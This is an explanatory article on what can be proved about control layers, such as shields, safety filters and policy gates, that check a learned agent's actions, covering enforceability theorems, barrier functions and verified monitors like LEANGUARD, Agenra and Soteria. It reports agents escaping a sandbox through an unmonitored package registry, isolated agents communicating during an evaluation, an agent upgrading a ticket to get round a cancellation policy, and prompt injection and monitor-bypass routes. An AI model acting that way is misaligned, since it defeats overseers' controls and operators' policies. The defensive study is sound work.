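# What can be proved about discrete-time control layers around learned agents, and what the proofs leave out

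## What is a control layer around a learned agent, and what does a proof about it say?

A control layer is a program that sits between a learned agent and the system the agent acts on. Each time the agent proposes an action, the layer determines whether that action goes ahead. The agent may be a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal), or a language model that sends emails and moves money by calling software tools. The system it acts on, which control engineers call the plant, can be a robot, a water tank or a shop's order database.

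Several fields have developed control layers under different names. Reinforcement-learning researchers call them shields, control engineers call them safety filters or run time assurance, and developers of language-model agents call them guardrails or gates. Usage also varies within a field. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses "run time assurance" for every mechanism that monitors a system and intervenes. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses it only for switching to a trusted backup, and uses "safety filter" for small corrections to an action.

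### One cycle of operation

The systems run in discrete time: they pass through numbered steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each step is one round of observing, proposing, deciding and acting. Write $x[k]$ for the state of the plant at step k, meaning everything about it that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation of the state and proposes an action $a[k]$. The layer turns the proposal into the executed action $u[k]$, which may or may not equal $a[k]$. Then the plant moves to its next state:

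$$x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k], w[k])$$

Here $w[k]$ is the disturbance, which is anything that affects the plant but that neither the agent nor the layer chooses, such as wind or another program writing to the same database. The function $f$ is the model of the plant. Control theorists often write the equation in continuous time, as Eslami and Yu (2026) do in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*; the discrete version tracks the state only at the steps. The distinction between $a[k]$ and $u[k]$ is standard, and *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) calls them the "desired input" and "actual input".

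A water tank is a simple plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical safety rule, that the level should never fall below 1 litre. Suppose the tank holds 5 litres, the agent proposes to draw 4.5, and rain may add 0 to 0.5 litres during the step. The model is $x[k+1] = x[k] - u[k] + w[k]$, so without rain the proposal would leave 0.5 litres. A layer with access to this equation can execute a draw of 4 litres instead.

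The cycle is much the same when the plant is a database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer for customer-service agents. In its opening example, an attacker has planted an instruction in text that the agent reads, and the agent proposes to exchange an item and bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The layer intercepts the call, takes a snapshot of the shop's records, and checks the call against a written policy, the snapshot and a journal of earlier events. It denies the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the account. The agent then asks the customer and reissues the call, which passes. Before the tool runs, the layer enters a reservation in the journal so that the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

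Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines a gate for an assistant that handles email and payments. The gate can allow a proposed action, block it, or substitute another. To block an action, the layer executes a "no-op", an action with no outside effect. This is a good default for payments, since a transfer that never happens leaves the accounts as they were. A car at speed has no such action, because it keeps moving whatever the layer does, so layers on physical systems tend to substitute another action instead.

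A replacement can be a slight correction, as with the tank, or an entirely different action. The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) executes the proposal if the predicted next state lies in the safe set, and otherwise executes what a fixed backup policy would do. A simpler, trusted behaviour that the layer hands control to is called the fallback. The Simplex architecture, an early and influential design, switches from a high-performance controller to a backup.

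A layer can also lower the agent's permissions, which restricts later steps as well as the current one. Sankar and colleagues ran one set of tests in which agents could read the customer's own records and public data but could not change anything. Attacks that gave the malicious instruction directly to the agent succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% without the layer. Agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 12.5% instead of 53.1%, mostly because many tasks require changing a record. Permissions can cover the controller as well as tools. Eslami and Yu define agency as authority, during operation, over the controller's parameters, the choice among control laws, the way its components connect, and its goals.

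### Why the proofs are about the layer

The agents that Sankar and colleagues tested have between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters what an agent will propose in a new situation. A person can, however, read the rules in the control layer. The policies for retail, airline and telecom service contain 45 rules in 583 lines of code, not counting the program that evaluates the rules and the adapter that reads the database.

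Testing an agent thoroughly does not prove it safe. Kang and Kim (2026) give the logical reason in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. (In the title, $\Pi_1$ labels claims about every case, and $\Sigma_1$ labels claims that some case exists.) A program is safe if no input, over any number of steps, leads to a violation. One bad input refutes that claim, but passed tests establish it only if they are known to cover every case, which is never so for a real machine. Their example is the sandbox, or isolated test environment, from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

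Kang and Kim argue that Alan Turing's undecidability theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones. A particular program written with a proof in mind can still be proved safe.

A control layer makes such a proof feasible because the proof can cover every sequence of proposals, including the worst, without assuming anything about how the agent chooses them. Alshiekh and colleagues make this point about shields, whose guarantee depends on the learner's inputs and outputs and hardly at all on its inner workings. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the practical attraction is that developers can retrain or replace the agent without redoing the safety argument. The same paper warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems loses this benefit. Retraining can invalidate a proof that assumes, say,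 that the agent's proposals change only slowly, because the retrained agent may not satisfy that assumption.

The time available to the layer also matters. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, contrasts SayCan, in which a language model plans a robot's tasks on a timescale of seconds, with RT-2, in which a model issues the robot's movements several times a second. SayCan leaves time for a runtime check, whereas RT-2 has essentially no formal guarantee. The survey concludes more generally that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast control loop. A handful of systems is weak evidence for a general rule, though the reasoning behind it seems sound.

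### Safety and liveness properties

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) divides the properties one may want to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "The tank never falls below 1 litre." A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer."

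Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the division exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs, namely the acceptable ones. Let $\sigma_i$ stand for the first i states of a run $\sigma$, let $\alpha$ be any finite sequence of states and $\beta$ any infinite one. Then a property P is

- a safety property if $\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$. Every unacceptable run goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it.
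- a liveness property if $\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still make the run acceptable.

A log is always finite, so it can show violations of some guarantees but not others. If a tank reads 0.9 litres at step 40, it has broken its rule, and no later reading can change that. A customer who has waited a year has not refuted the promise of an eventual answer, since the answer may come tomorrow. With a deadline, such as "an answer within 100 steps", the promise becomes a safety property, because by step 101 we can tell whether it was broken.

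Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the demand "finish the refund without exceeding the limit", finishing the refund is the liveness part and staying within the limit is the safety part. Proving only the safety part can establish very little, because a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, as Hillel Wayne notes in the newsletter Computer Things. For example, a payments layer can stay within a spending limit by blocking every transfer.

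Each type has its own method of proof. Safety is usually proved with an invariant, a statement about the state that is true at the start, that no single step can make false, and that rules out a violation. Induction on the number of steps then shows that the invariant holds throughout every run, however long. In Lamport's example, one process adds messages to a buffer with room for b messages, and another removes them. The claim is that the number of messages n always satisfies $0 \le n \le b$. This claim is too weak to serve as the invariant, because it allows a state in which the buffer is full and the first process is about to add a message. Lamport therefore proves a stronger statement, which also tracks where each process is in its code and requires the buffer to have room whenever the first process is about to add a message. Finding the right strengthening is often the hard part of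 a safety proof. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

### The form of the theorems

Theorems about control layers have the same general form. If certain assumptions hold about the plant, the observations, the disturbances and the way the parts connect, then the run has property P for every permitted starting state, every sequence of proposals and every sequence of disturbances within the stated bounds. The run here is a run of the model, which is a mathematical description of the plant, agent and layer. The proof assumes, without showing, that a real machine behaves like the model.

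For example, Sankar and colleagues prove that if their checker returns "allow", the proposed call satisfies the policy, according to a definition of the policy language that is independent of the checker's code. The conclusion that matters to a shop, that the agent cannot cause a change the policy denies, follows only if the observations also accurately reflect the real database and every consequential call passes through the layer.

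Both kinds of assumption can fail while the theorem stays true. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a transaction. When Sankar and colleagues audited suspicious episodes, they found some in which this model had produced incorrect confirmations, so the layer had correctly applied the policy to false evidence. The other kind of assumption failed in the July escape. According to Kang and Kim, the agents left through the package registry, a component with limited internet access, and the sandbox's monitor did not cover that path.

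### What a computer checks

Lamport defined a formal proof as one detailed and precise enough for a computer to check, unlike the informal proofs mathematicians use to convince one another. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is now a common choice for writing formal proofs. An author writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof in Lean, and its core program, the kernel, verifies that the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, regardless of who or what found it. Authors can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", but a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals it. Sankar and colleagues use a script that rejects theorems with gaps or non-standard axioms. They write and check the proofs once, when they build the policy, and the layer only evaluates the rules at run time.

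If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is proved as written, but it may not be the theorem somebody wanted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, draws this distinction. For example, if the definition of "transfer" leaves out refunds, a correct proof that no transfer exceeds the limit puts no limit on refunds.

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, describe fixes for three flaws that an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models. Each flaw made it possible to prove "False", from which every other statement follows. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they threatened people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not people who check their own. The Lean manual recommends using several independently written kernels to check untrusted proofs, including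 AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. That helps, though one of the three bogus proofs also got past an independent checker.

According to Kang and Kim, a checked safety proof still depends on a sound checker, a consistent underlying theory, definitions that capture what people mean by safety, and a model that matches the deployed system. Mathematicians accept the first three as shared background. Kang and Kim argue that the match between model and system is different because an adversary can test it on the deployed system.

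### Four guarantees

The guarantees that people prove for control layers come in four kinds.

- Forbidden actions blocked: the layer never executes an action that a stated rule excludes, given the current state or the history.
- Safe region kept: the state never leaves a chosen set, which engineers often prove with a barrier function, a function of the state that stays non-negative as long as the state is inside.
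- Instability never rising: a chosen measure of trouble is never higher at one step than it was at the step before.
- Eventual settling: after some finite number of steps the system, or a named part of it, stays settled, and the usual evidence is a Lyapunov function, a kind of distance from the target that shrinks at every step.

A finite record of a single run can refute any of these guarantees except eventual settling, which is the only liveness property among them.

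## Which forbidden actions can a layer block with certainty?

A control layer can enforce a rule with certainty if each violation happens at a single action that the layer can recognise before it runs. One such rule is "Never transfer more than 100 euros to one person in a day." The rule "A confirmation eventually follows every payment" doesn't meet this condition, because no single action breaks it. Computer scientists worked out most of this distinction while studying programs that supervise other programs, before language-model agents existed.

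### Monitors that stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only follow a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. The monitor can use the steps so far and the step about to happen, but it has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done with different inputs.

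A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions. It must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself, because the monitor observes only one run. It must not rely on later steps to correct an unacceptable beginning, because the program may stop at any moment. And every unacceptable run must become recognisably unacceptable after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some definite step. Schneider showed that any policy meeting all three conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

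A ban on information leaks fails the first condition. Suppose a program must not reveal a secret number through its output. A single run that prints 7 can't show whether the program leaks, because we need at least one more run to see whether the output changes when the secret does. A requirement that nobody waits forever for a resource fails the third condition because it is a liveness property.

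A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is violated at an identifiable moment, but the monitor cannot prevent that moment from arriving, because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the rule counts ten execution steps instead of ten seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, though the person may still wait longer than ten seconds. To enforce a rule, the monitor has to control whatever would break it. A layer on a moving car has the same problem, because halting the program does not stop the car.

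A monitor can partly get around these limits by enforcing a stricter policy that implies the desired one. Schneider's example is "no sending of messages after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second. This prevents leaks from files into later messages without comparing runs, but it also blocks many harmless messages.

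### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the monitor more powers. An edit automaton can suppress an action without ending the program, and it can insert actions of its own. By combining the two, it can hold an action back and release it later. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

The automaton can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment in a buffer until the program issues the confirmation, then executing both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never happens, so the rule still holds.

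Delaying the payment works only if the payment can wait and the program can continue as though it had gone through. A language-model agent usually reads the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. If the confirmation must include a receipt number, the agent cannot write it before the payment is made. Since the automaton holds the payment until the confirmation is written, neither step can happen.

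### Ray's theorem about gates

Ray worked out what remains when a gate must decide on each action immediately and cannot take an action back.

A policy P is a set of infinite sequences of actions, the acceptable ones. A finite sequence is a bad prefix if no continuation of it belongs to P, and a good prefix otherwise. Ray makes two demands on the gate:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that the gate carries out comply with P.
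- Transparency: if the agent's proposals comply with P, the gate carries out every one of them, unchanged and at once.

Ray's Theorem 1 establishes that, for any policy P that at least one run satisfies, a sound and transparent gate exists if and only if P is a safety property and the gate can recognise the good prefixes. Without the transparency requirement, the question would be trivial because the gate could block everything.

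The precise meaning of "recognise" depends on the type of gate. For a gate that can run any program, it means that some algorithm determines, for every finite sequence of actions, whether it is a good prefix. Ray states the theorem mainly for simpler gates, which have a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as an address, and counters. Rule languages for agents typically need no more.

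**From the policy to the gate.** Suppose P is a safety property and we have a recogniser for its good prefixes. The gate keeps the sequence u of actions carried out so far. When the agent proposes a, the gate follows one rule:

$$\text{allow } a \iff ua \text{ is a good prefix of } P$$

Otherwise it executes a no-op and leaves u unchanged. The empty sequence is good, because some run satisfies P, and no step can turn a good sequence into a bad one. By induction, every sequence the gate carries out is good. Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, so the gate never carries out a violating run. The gate is also transparent, because every prefix of a compliant run is good, so the rule never blocks one.

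A sound and transparent gate for P can exist only if P is a safety property. Suppose such a gate exists but P is not a safety property. Then some run $x = x_1 x_2 x_3 \ldots$ violates P even though every finite beginning of it could still turn into a compliant run. Let the agent propose the actions of x in order, and suppose the gate has allowed the first t − 1 of them. Some compliant run z begins with $x_1 \ldots x_t$, and transparency requires the gate to allow $x_t$ when the agent is proposing z. The gate has the same history and the same proposal when the agent is proposing x, so it allows $x_t$ there too. By induction it allows all of x, which violates P, and this contradicts the assumption that the gate is sound.

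It remains to show that the gate can recognise good prefixes, meaning that it allows every action in a finite sequence exactly when the sequence is good. If the sequence is good, it begins some compliant run, so by transparency the gate must allow every action in it. If the sequence is bad, by soundness the gate must refuse the action that first makes it bad.

The second half of the proof, as Ray wrote it, needs a repair. Ray defines soundness as the absence of bad prefixes among the actions carried out. The run x has no bad prefix, so it counts as safe and there is no contradiction. Under this definition, a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing the confirmation rule. The proof works if soundness also requires every endless run of executed actions to belong to P. For safety properties the two definitions agree on endless runs, so the repair does not change which safety properties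 a gate can enforce.

Suppose an agent under the confirmation rule makes a payment and then sends unrelated emails forever. The gate has to allow the payment, because a confirmation might come next, and it has to allow each email for the same reason. The confirmation never comes, even though no single decision is wrong. Blocking the payment would be safe, but it would also stop an agent that was going to confirm. Substituting other actions does not help, and Ray shows that deciding at random does not either. Edit automata avoid this problem only because they can delay the payment, so a gate can enforce a strict subset of the policies an edit automaton can.

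Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable, but doesn't guarantee that the customer gets a confirmation. Suppose the confirmation must be among the five actions after the payment. If the first four are other actions, the gate then blocks everything except the confirmation. An agent that never sends it can take no further action.

### The email and payments assistant

Ray gives the email and payments assistant three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. It must never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

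The cap needs one running total for each pair of recipient and day. If the agent proposes to transfer an amount v to recipient k on day w, and the cap is c, the gate allows the transfer exactly when

$$\text{spent}[k,w] + v \le c$$

and then adds v to the total. Take a cap of 100 euros and four proposals on the same day:

| Proposal | Recipient's total if it goes ahead | Decision | Recorded total afterwards |
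|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to Ana | 60 | Allow | Ana 60 |
| 50 to Ana | 110 | Block | Ana 60 |
| 50 to Ben | 50 | Allow | Ben 50 |
| 40 to Ana | 100 | Allow | Ana 100 |

The agent cannot get around the cap by splitting a large transfer into small ones, because the gate adds them up. The theorem requires the fourth transfer to pass, even though the agent has already tried to exceed the cap. Ray's gate decides from the actions it has carried out, so blocked attempts cannot affect its later decisions. A layer that cuts an agent's permissions after three refused attempts would need a record of those attempts, which Ray's definition does not provide.

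Revoked access is even easier to check, since one bit of memory is enough. The ban on emailing personal data is harder. A layer can check the recipient against a list exactly, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgment, which in practice has to come from another model. Theorem 1 takes correct judgments as given. If that model makes mistakes, the guarantee becomes statistical. An operator who wants certainty can use Schneider's method and enforce a stricter rule that needs no judgment, such as "no email to anyone off the list".

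### What the proof takes for granted

Ray's theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the gate receives every action, has correct information, and runs as its designer wrote it.

**Complete mediation** means that every effect the agent can have passes through the layer. This depends on how actions are defined as well as how they are routed. Schneider points out that "no sending after reading a file" works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. For example, the definition must cover a web request that carries data in its address.

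Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives an unusually explicit list of such conditions. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Dongol compares an agent that may obey such instructions with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys them. The agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent could not leak as well. One theorem says, roughly, that this holds if the monitor withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives the tools back. Here too a strict rule about single runs prevents a leak that only a comparison of runs could reveal. Dongol checked the proofs by computer, and they apply to a real system only if it meets seven assumptions:

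- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or alter steps.
- The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can observe.
- The attacker cannot observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
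- Starting a new session erases everything the model has retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to the sources that the system treats as trusted.

Ordinary product features break several of these. A browser that the monitor does not control breaks the second, a memory that carries notes between sessions breaks the sixth, and a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers breaks the seventh. Even showing the user a reply can leak information to an attacker if the reply contains an image that loads from the attacker's server.

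The payments cap also depends on the layer handling one request at a time. Suppose the agent proposes two transfers of 60 euros to Ana at the same moment. If the layer checks both before it records either, the total is zero at each check, so both transfers pass and Ana receives 120 euros. The formula is correct, but it assumes that nothing happens between the check and the update.

**True inputs** are the facts on which the layer bases its decisions. In Ray's example, a trusted clock supplies the date. If the agent supplied it, the agent could report a new day whenever it reached the cap. The recipient's identity matters just as much. If Ana has two account numbers, she has two totals and can receive 200 euros.

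A **tamper-proof monitor** is a monitor the agent cannot change. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the monitor's variables or rules, because a program that can reset a counter can exceed the cap the counter enforces. Designers often assume this separation, but it can fail. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation that July.

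**A correct policy** forbids what its author wanted to forbid. The daily cap of 100 euros in the table applies to each recipient separately, so the gate correctly allowed 150 euros to leave the account in one day. If the user meant to limit total spending, the policy is wrong, because an agent with a hundred recipients could send 10,000 euros a day.

Software can find only some of the mistakes in a policy. Ray considers a basic check, whether a policy can ever block anything. If the policy language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can compare them with zero, a policy can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can answer the question for every policy. Caps and revocations need only counters that go up, and an algorithm can always answer the question for policies restricted to these. Once a total has passed the cap, its exact size no longer matters, which leaves finitely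 many cases, and one recipient can stand in for all the others. A policy author therefore has a reason to prefer a less expressive language.

### Agenra: a verified core in an unverified program

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language whose checker runs as compiled Lean code. Many of the proofs are therefore about the functions that make the decisions in operation, rather than a separate description of them.

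The main example is an agent that may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application installs the rules. The text must carry the label "Public" and must come from a function called Sanitize, which picks out the approved fields. The address must be the one that a particular directory lookup returned. To propose the email, the agent passes references to stored values instead of the text itself. The Lean core retrieves those values and checks them, so the agent cannot submit the sanitized text for checking and then send the raw report. If the call passes, the core deducts it from the quota before the surrounding Python program calls the mail tool. A failed call still counts, because the email may have been sent anyway.

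The Lean proofs cover, among other things, how the core allocates quotas, how it traces a value back to the operation that produced it, and how it uses up a one-time approval before the call. Shivakumar and her co-authors list what the proofs leave to trust. The Python program has to translate the policy, carry requests to and from the core, and call exactly the tool and arguments that the core approved. If an agent framework records a refusal as an error and makes the call anyway, the refused call goes through despite the proofs. The separation between agent and monitor also relies on Python features that do not isolate arbitrary Python code.

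The core also relies on what developers declare about their tools. In one test, a batch tool's declaration omitted a deletion, and the monitor let the deletion through. Similarly, Sanitize's output is labeled "Public" because a developer specified that label, and no theorem shows that the function removes every secret.

The first version of the report policy required the text to be labelled "Public" but did not restrict where it came from, so the agent could send Alice public text that had nothing to do with the report. When the researchers replayed calls captured from agents, the monitor admitted five of this kind, whereas a guard they had written by hand admitted none. Adding the rule about Sanitize blocked all five and still allowed all six legitimate orderings of the steps. The agent could still run an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result, until a further rule restricted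 what may go into Sanitize. The proofs were correct throughout, but the policy lacked rules that its writers had not thought of, and the monitor cannot supply missing rules.

Editing a policy can also break it. Suppose an agent has two permissions, the first to delete B once and the second to delete A once, and the monitor always uses the first one that fits. The agent can delete A and then B, as intended. If a developer widens the first permission to "delete A or B once", deleting A uses up that permission, so the agent can no longer delete B afterward but can delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues use Lean to check whether a revision preserves every sequence of calls that worked before. In a test set of 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, the check approved all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

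This check protects usefulness but not safety. For example, raising the report's quota from one email to two preserves every old workflow but also permits the second email that the original task ruled out.

### Soteria: a verified plan with a monitor behind it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does much of the proving before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes a plan in a small programming language. Each tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. The program verifier Dafny checks that the plan satisfies every precondition, cannot get stuck, and obeys the policy on every path.

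For example, an airline's policy lets the agent cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. A plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it would fail verification because it never checks for flown segments. The verifier reports which rule the plan broke, and the model tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

By default, the agent may depart from a verified plan, so a second component, a monitor, checks each proposed call during execution. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and blocks the call if the extended record would break a rule, which is the same construction as Ray's gate. Most of the certainty comes from this monitor. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verified plans alone left 12 violations, and adding the monitor reduced that to zero. Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues report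 no violations, while the best rival method in any setting kept 93% of tasks free of violations. Since the monitor blocks calls by the same rules that define a violation, the zero mainly confirms that the implementation works. The plans give the agent a way to continue after the monitor blocks a call.

The guarantee depends on the tools' contracts being true. If a tool returns a result that its postcondition rules out, Soteria aborts the run, because the contract has proved false and the verified plan is no longer reliable. But the tool has already acted by then. The monitor also can't finish checking rules that depend on a tool's result until after the call. This delay is harmless when the tool looks something up, but it means the monitor can't use such a rule to stop a payment.

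Soteria also has rules that no gate can enforce, such as one requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can check in advance that every path in the plan that writes the file later reads it. Schneider excluded this kind of foresight from the monitors in his theorem, noting that it would make them more powerful. An agent that departs from the plan can still write the file and stop, and the check at the end of the task detects the missing read too late to prevent the violation. Soteria's strict mode blocks calls that aren't in the plan, but it can only prompt the agent to make a missing one.

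People remain responsible for the rules. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and the researchers checked and completed the drafts. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas in all. While auditing their results, the researchers still found rules to correct and add.

One test run shows how hard it is to write down everything a policy means. An agent working without any guard upgraded a ticket to business class so that it could cancel a booking that did not otherwise qualify for cancellation. The airline's policy does not permit this workaround. Soteria's two cancellation formulas require a check for flown segments and one of several grounds for cancelling, such as a business-class cabin. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked the booking up again and found no flown segments would satisfy both.

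## How can a layer keep a moving system inside a safe region?

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall across the road is 20 metres away, the car will hit it whatever the agent or the layer does. The last chance to prevent the crash was at least five metres earlier. When a system keeps moving by itself, the layer therefore also has to refuse actions that are harmless at the time but lead to states with no safe action left. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any detector could register a fall.

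### Sets the system never has to leave

A set of states is invariant if the system, once inside, never leaves. This definition suits a plant whose controller is already fixed. A layer can still choose between actions, so it needs only a weaker property. A set C is controlled invariant if from every state in it some allowed action keeps the system in it:

$$\forall x \in C \;\; \exists u \in U \;\; \forall w \in W : \; f(x,u,w) \in C$$

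Here U is the set of allowed actions and W is the set of possible disturbances. The layer has to act before it knows the disturbance, so it must choose one action that works for every disturbance in W.

To prevent crashes, the layer keeps the car's braking distance no longer than its distance to the wall. The states that satisfy this rule form a controlled invariant set, since a car that brakes fully from any of them stays among them. The larger set of states in which the car has not yet hit the wall is not controlled invariant, because it includes a car at 20 m/s with 20 metres to go, which cannot stop in time. Lamport's buffer proof similarly needed a stricter condition than the property being proved.

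A system stays safe if it starts in a controlled invariant set that contains no unsafe state and the layer executes only actions that keep it in that set. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Barrier functions, shields and the Simplex architecture are three ways to obtain such a set and choose those actions.

### Barrier functions

The safe set of a barrier function h consists of the states where h is at least zero, so we can think of h as the remaining margin. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, state the usual condition for discrete time:

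$$h(x[k+1]) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x[k]), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the margin. With γ = 0.2, a step may use up a fifth of the margin, and with γ = 1, all of it.

Suppose h is non-negative at the start and the condition holds at every step. If $h(x[k]) \ge 0$, then $(1-\gamma)h(x[k]) \ge 0$ because $1-\gamma$ is not negative, and the condition then gives $h(x[k+1]) \ge 0$. By induction, h never becomes negative. Applying the condition repeatedly also gives $h(x[k]) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(x[0])$, which limits how fast the margin can shrink.

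A safety filter executes the allowed action closest to the agent's proposal $a[k]$:

$$u[k] = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - a[k]\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x[k],u)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x[k])$$

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, it is the closest allowed action. The formula leaves out disturbances, and when there are any, the condition has to hold for the worst one.

The filter works only if, in every state where h is non-negative, at least one action in U satisfies the condition. A function h with this property is called a valid barrier function, and Autenrieb and colleagues assume this property in their safety theorem. If no action in U satisfies the condition in one of these states, the optimisation has no solution there and the guarantee no longer holds.

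### A cart and a wall

A cart moves towards a wall and has to stay at least 0.5 m away from it. Let h be the distance beyond this stand-off, so that h = 1 puts the cart 1.5 m from the wall. Each step lasts 0.1 s, and the agent chooses a speed v between 0 and 2 m/s:

$$h[k+1] = h[k] - 0.1\,v[k]$$

With γ = 0.2, the barrier condition becomes a speed limit:

$$h[k] - 0.1\,v[k] \ge 0.8\,h[k] \iff v[k] \le 2\,h[k]$$

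Here are five steps with an agent that always asks for 2 m/s.

| Step k | h[k] (m) | Proposed speed (m/s) | Limit 2h[k] (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | h[k+1] (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 2 | 1.600 | 1.600 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 2 | 1.280 | 1.280 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 2 | 1.024 | 1.024 | 0.410 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 2 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.328 |

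Without the filter, the cart would reach the stand-off line after five steps and hit the wall after 0.75 seconds. With the filter, the margin after k steps is $0.8^k$ metres, which never reaches zero. No other sequence of proposals can bring the cart closer in the same number of steps.

With γ = 1, the limit is v ≤ 10h, so the cart runs at full speed for five steps and then stops abruptly on the line. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, but it also slows an agent that would have stopped in time anyway. In more complicated surroundings, a filter can leave the system stuck.

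The model lets the cart change speed instantly. With γ = 0.2, the sharpest change in the table is from 2 to 1.6 m/s in a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 4 m/s². Suppose the brakes can decelerate the cart at only 1 m/s². A cart moving at 2 m/s when h = 1 needs 2 m to stop but has only 1.5 m before the wall, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s even if it starts braking immediately. For this cart, h is not a valid barrier function. A valid one must also depend on speed, for instance by subtracting the braking distance from the margin. The example also assumes that the layer measures h exactly and without delay.

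Choosing the closest action at each step may not minimise interference over the whole run, because a small correction now can avoid several large ones later. Autenrieb and colleagues train a network to estimate how much correction a state will require in future, and their filter weighs that estimate against the size of the immediate correction. In simulations of a quadrotor avoiding two spherical obstacles, this roughly halved the total correction, averaged over 100 starting points not used in training. The filter still strictly enforces the barrier condition, and the network only influences the choice among actions that satisfy it. The safety proof therefore holds even if the network is badly trained, though the filter may then correct more than necessary.

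### Shields

A shield finds the safe set by search instead of a formula. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it before the agent starts, in five stages:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when they break the rule.
2. Write a finite abstraction of the plant, which specifies what can follow each action. It can be coarse, but it must include everything that the real plant can do.
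3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the layer answers with an action. The environment wins if the automaton ever reaches the error state.
4. Find the winning region, the states from which the layer can avoid losing forever. Start with all states except the error states. Delete every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the layer no answer within the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes.
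5. During operation, allow an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next.

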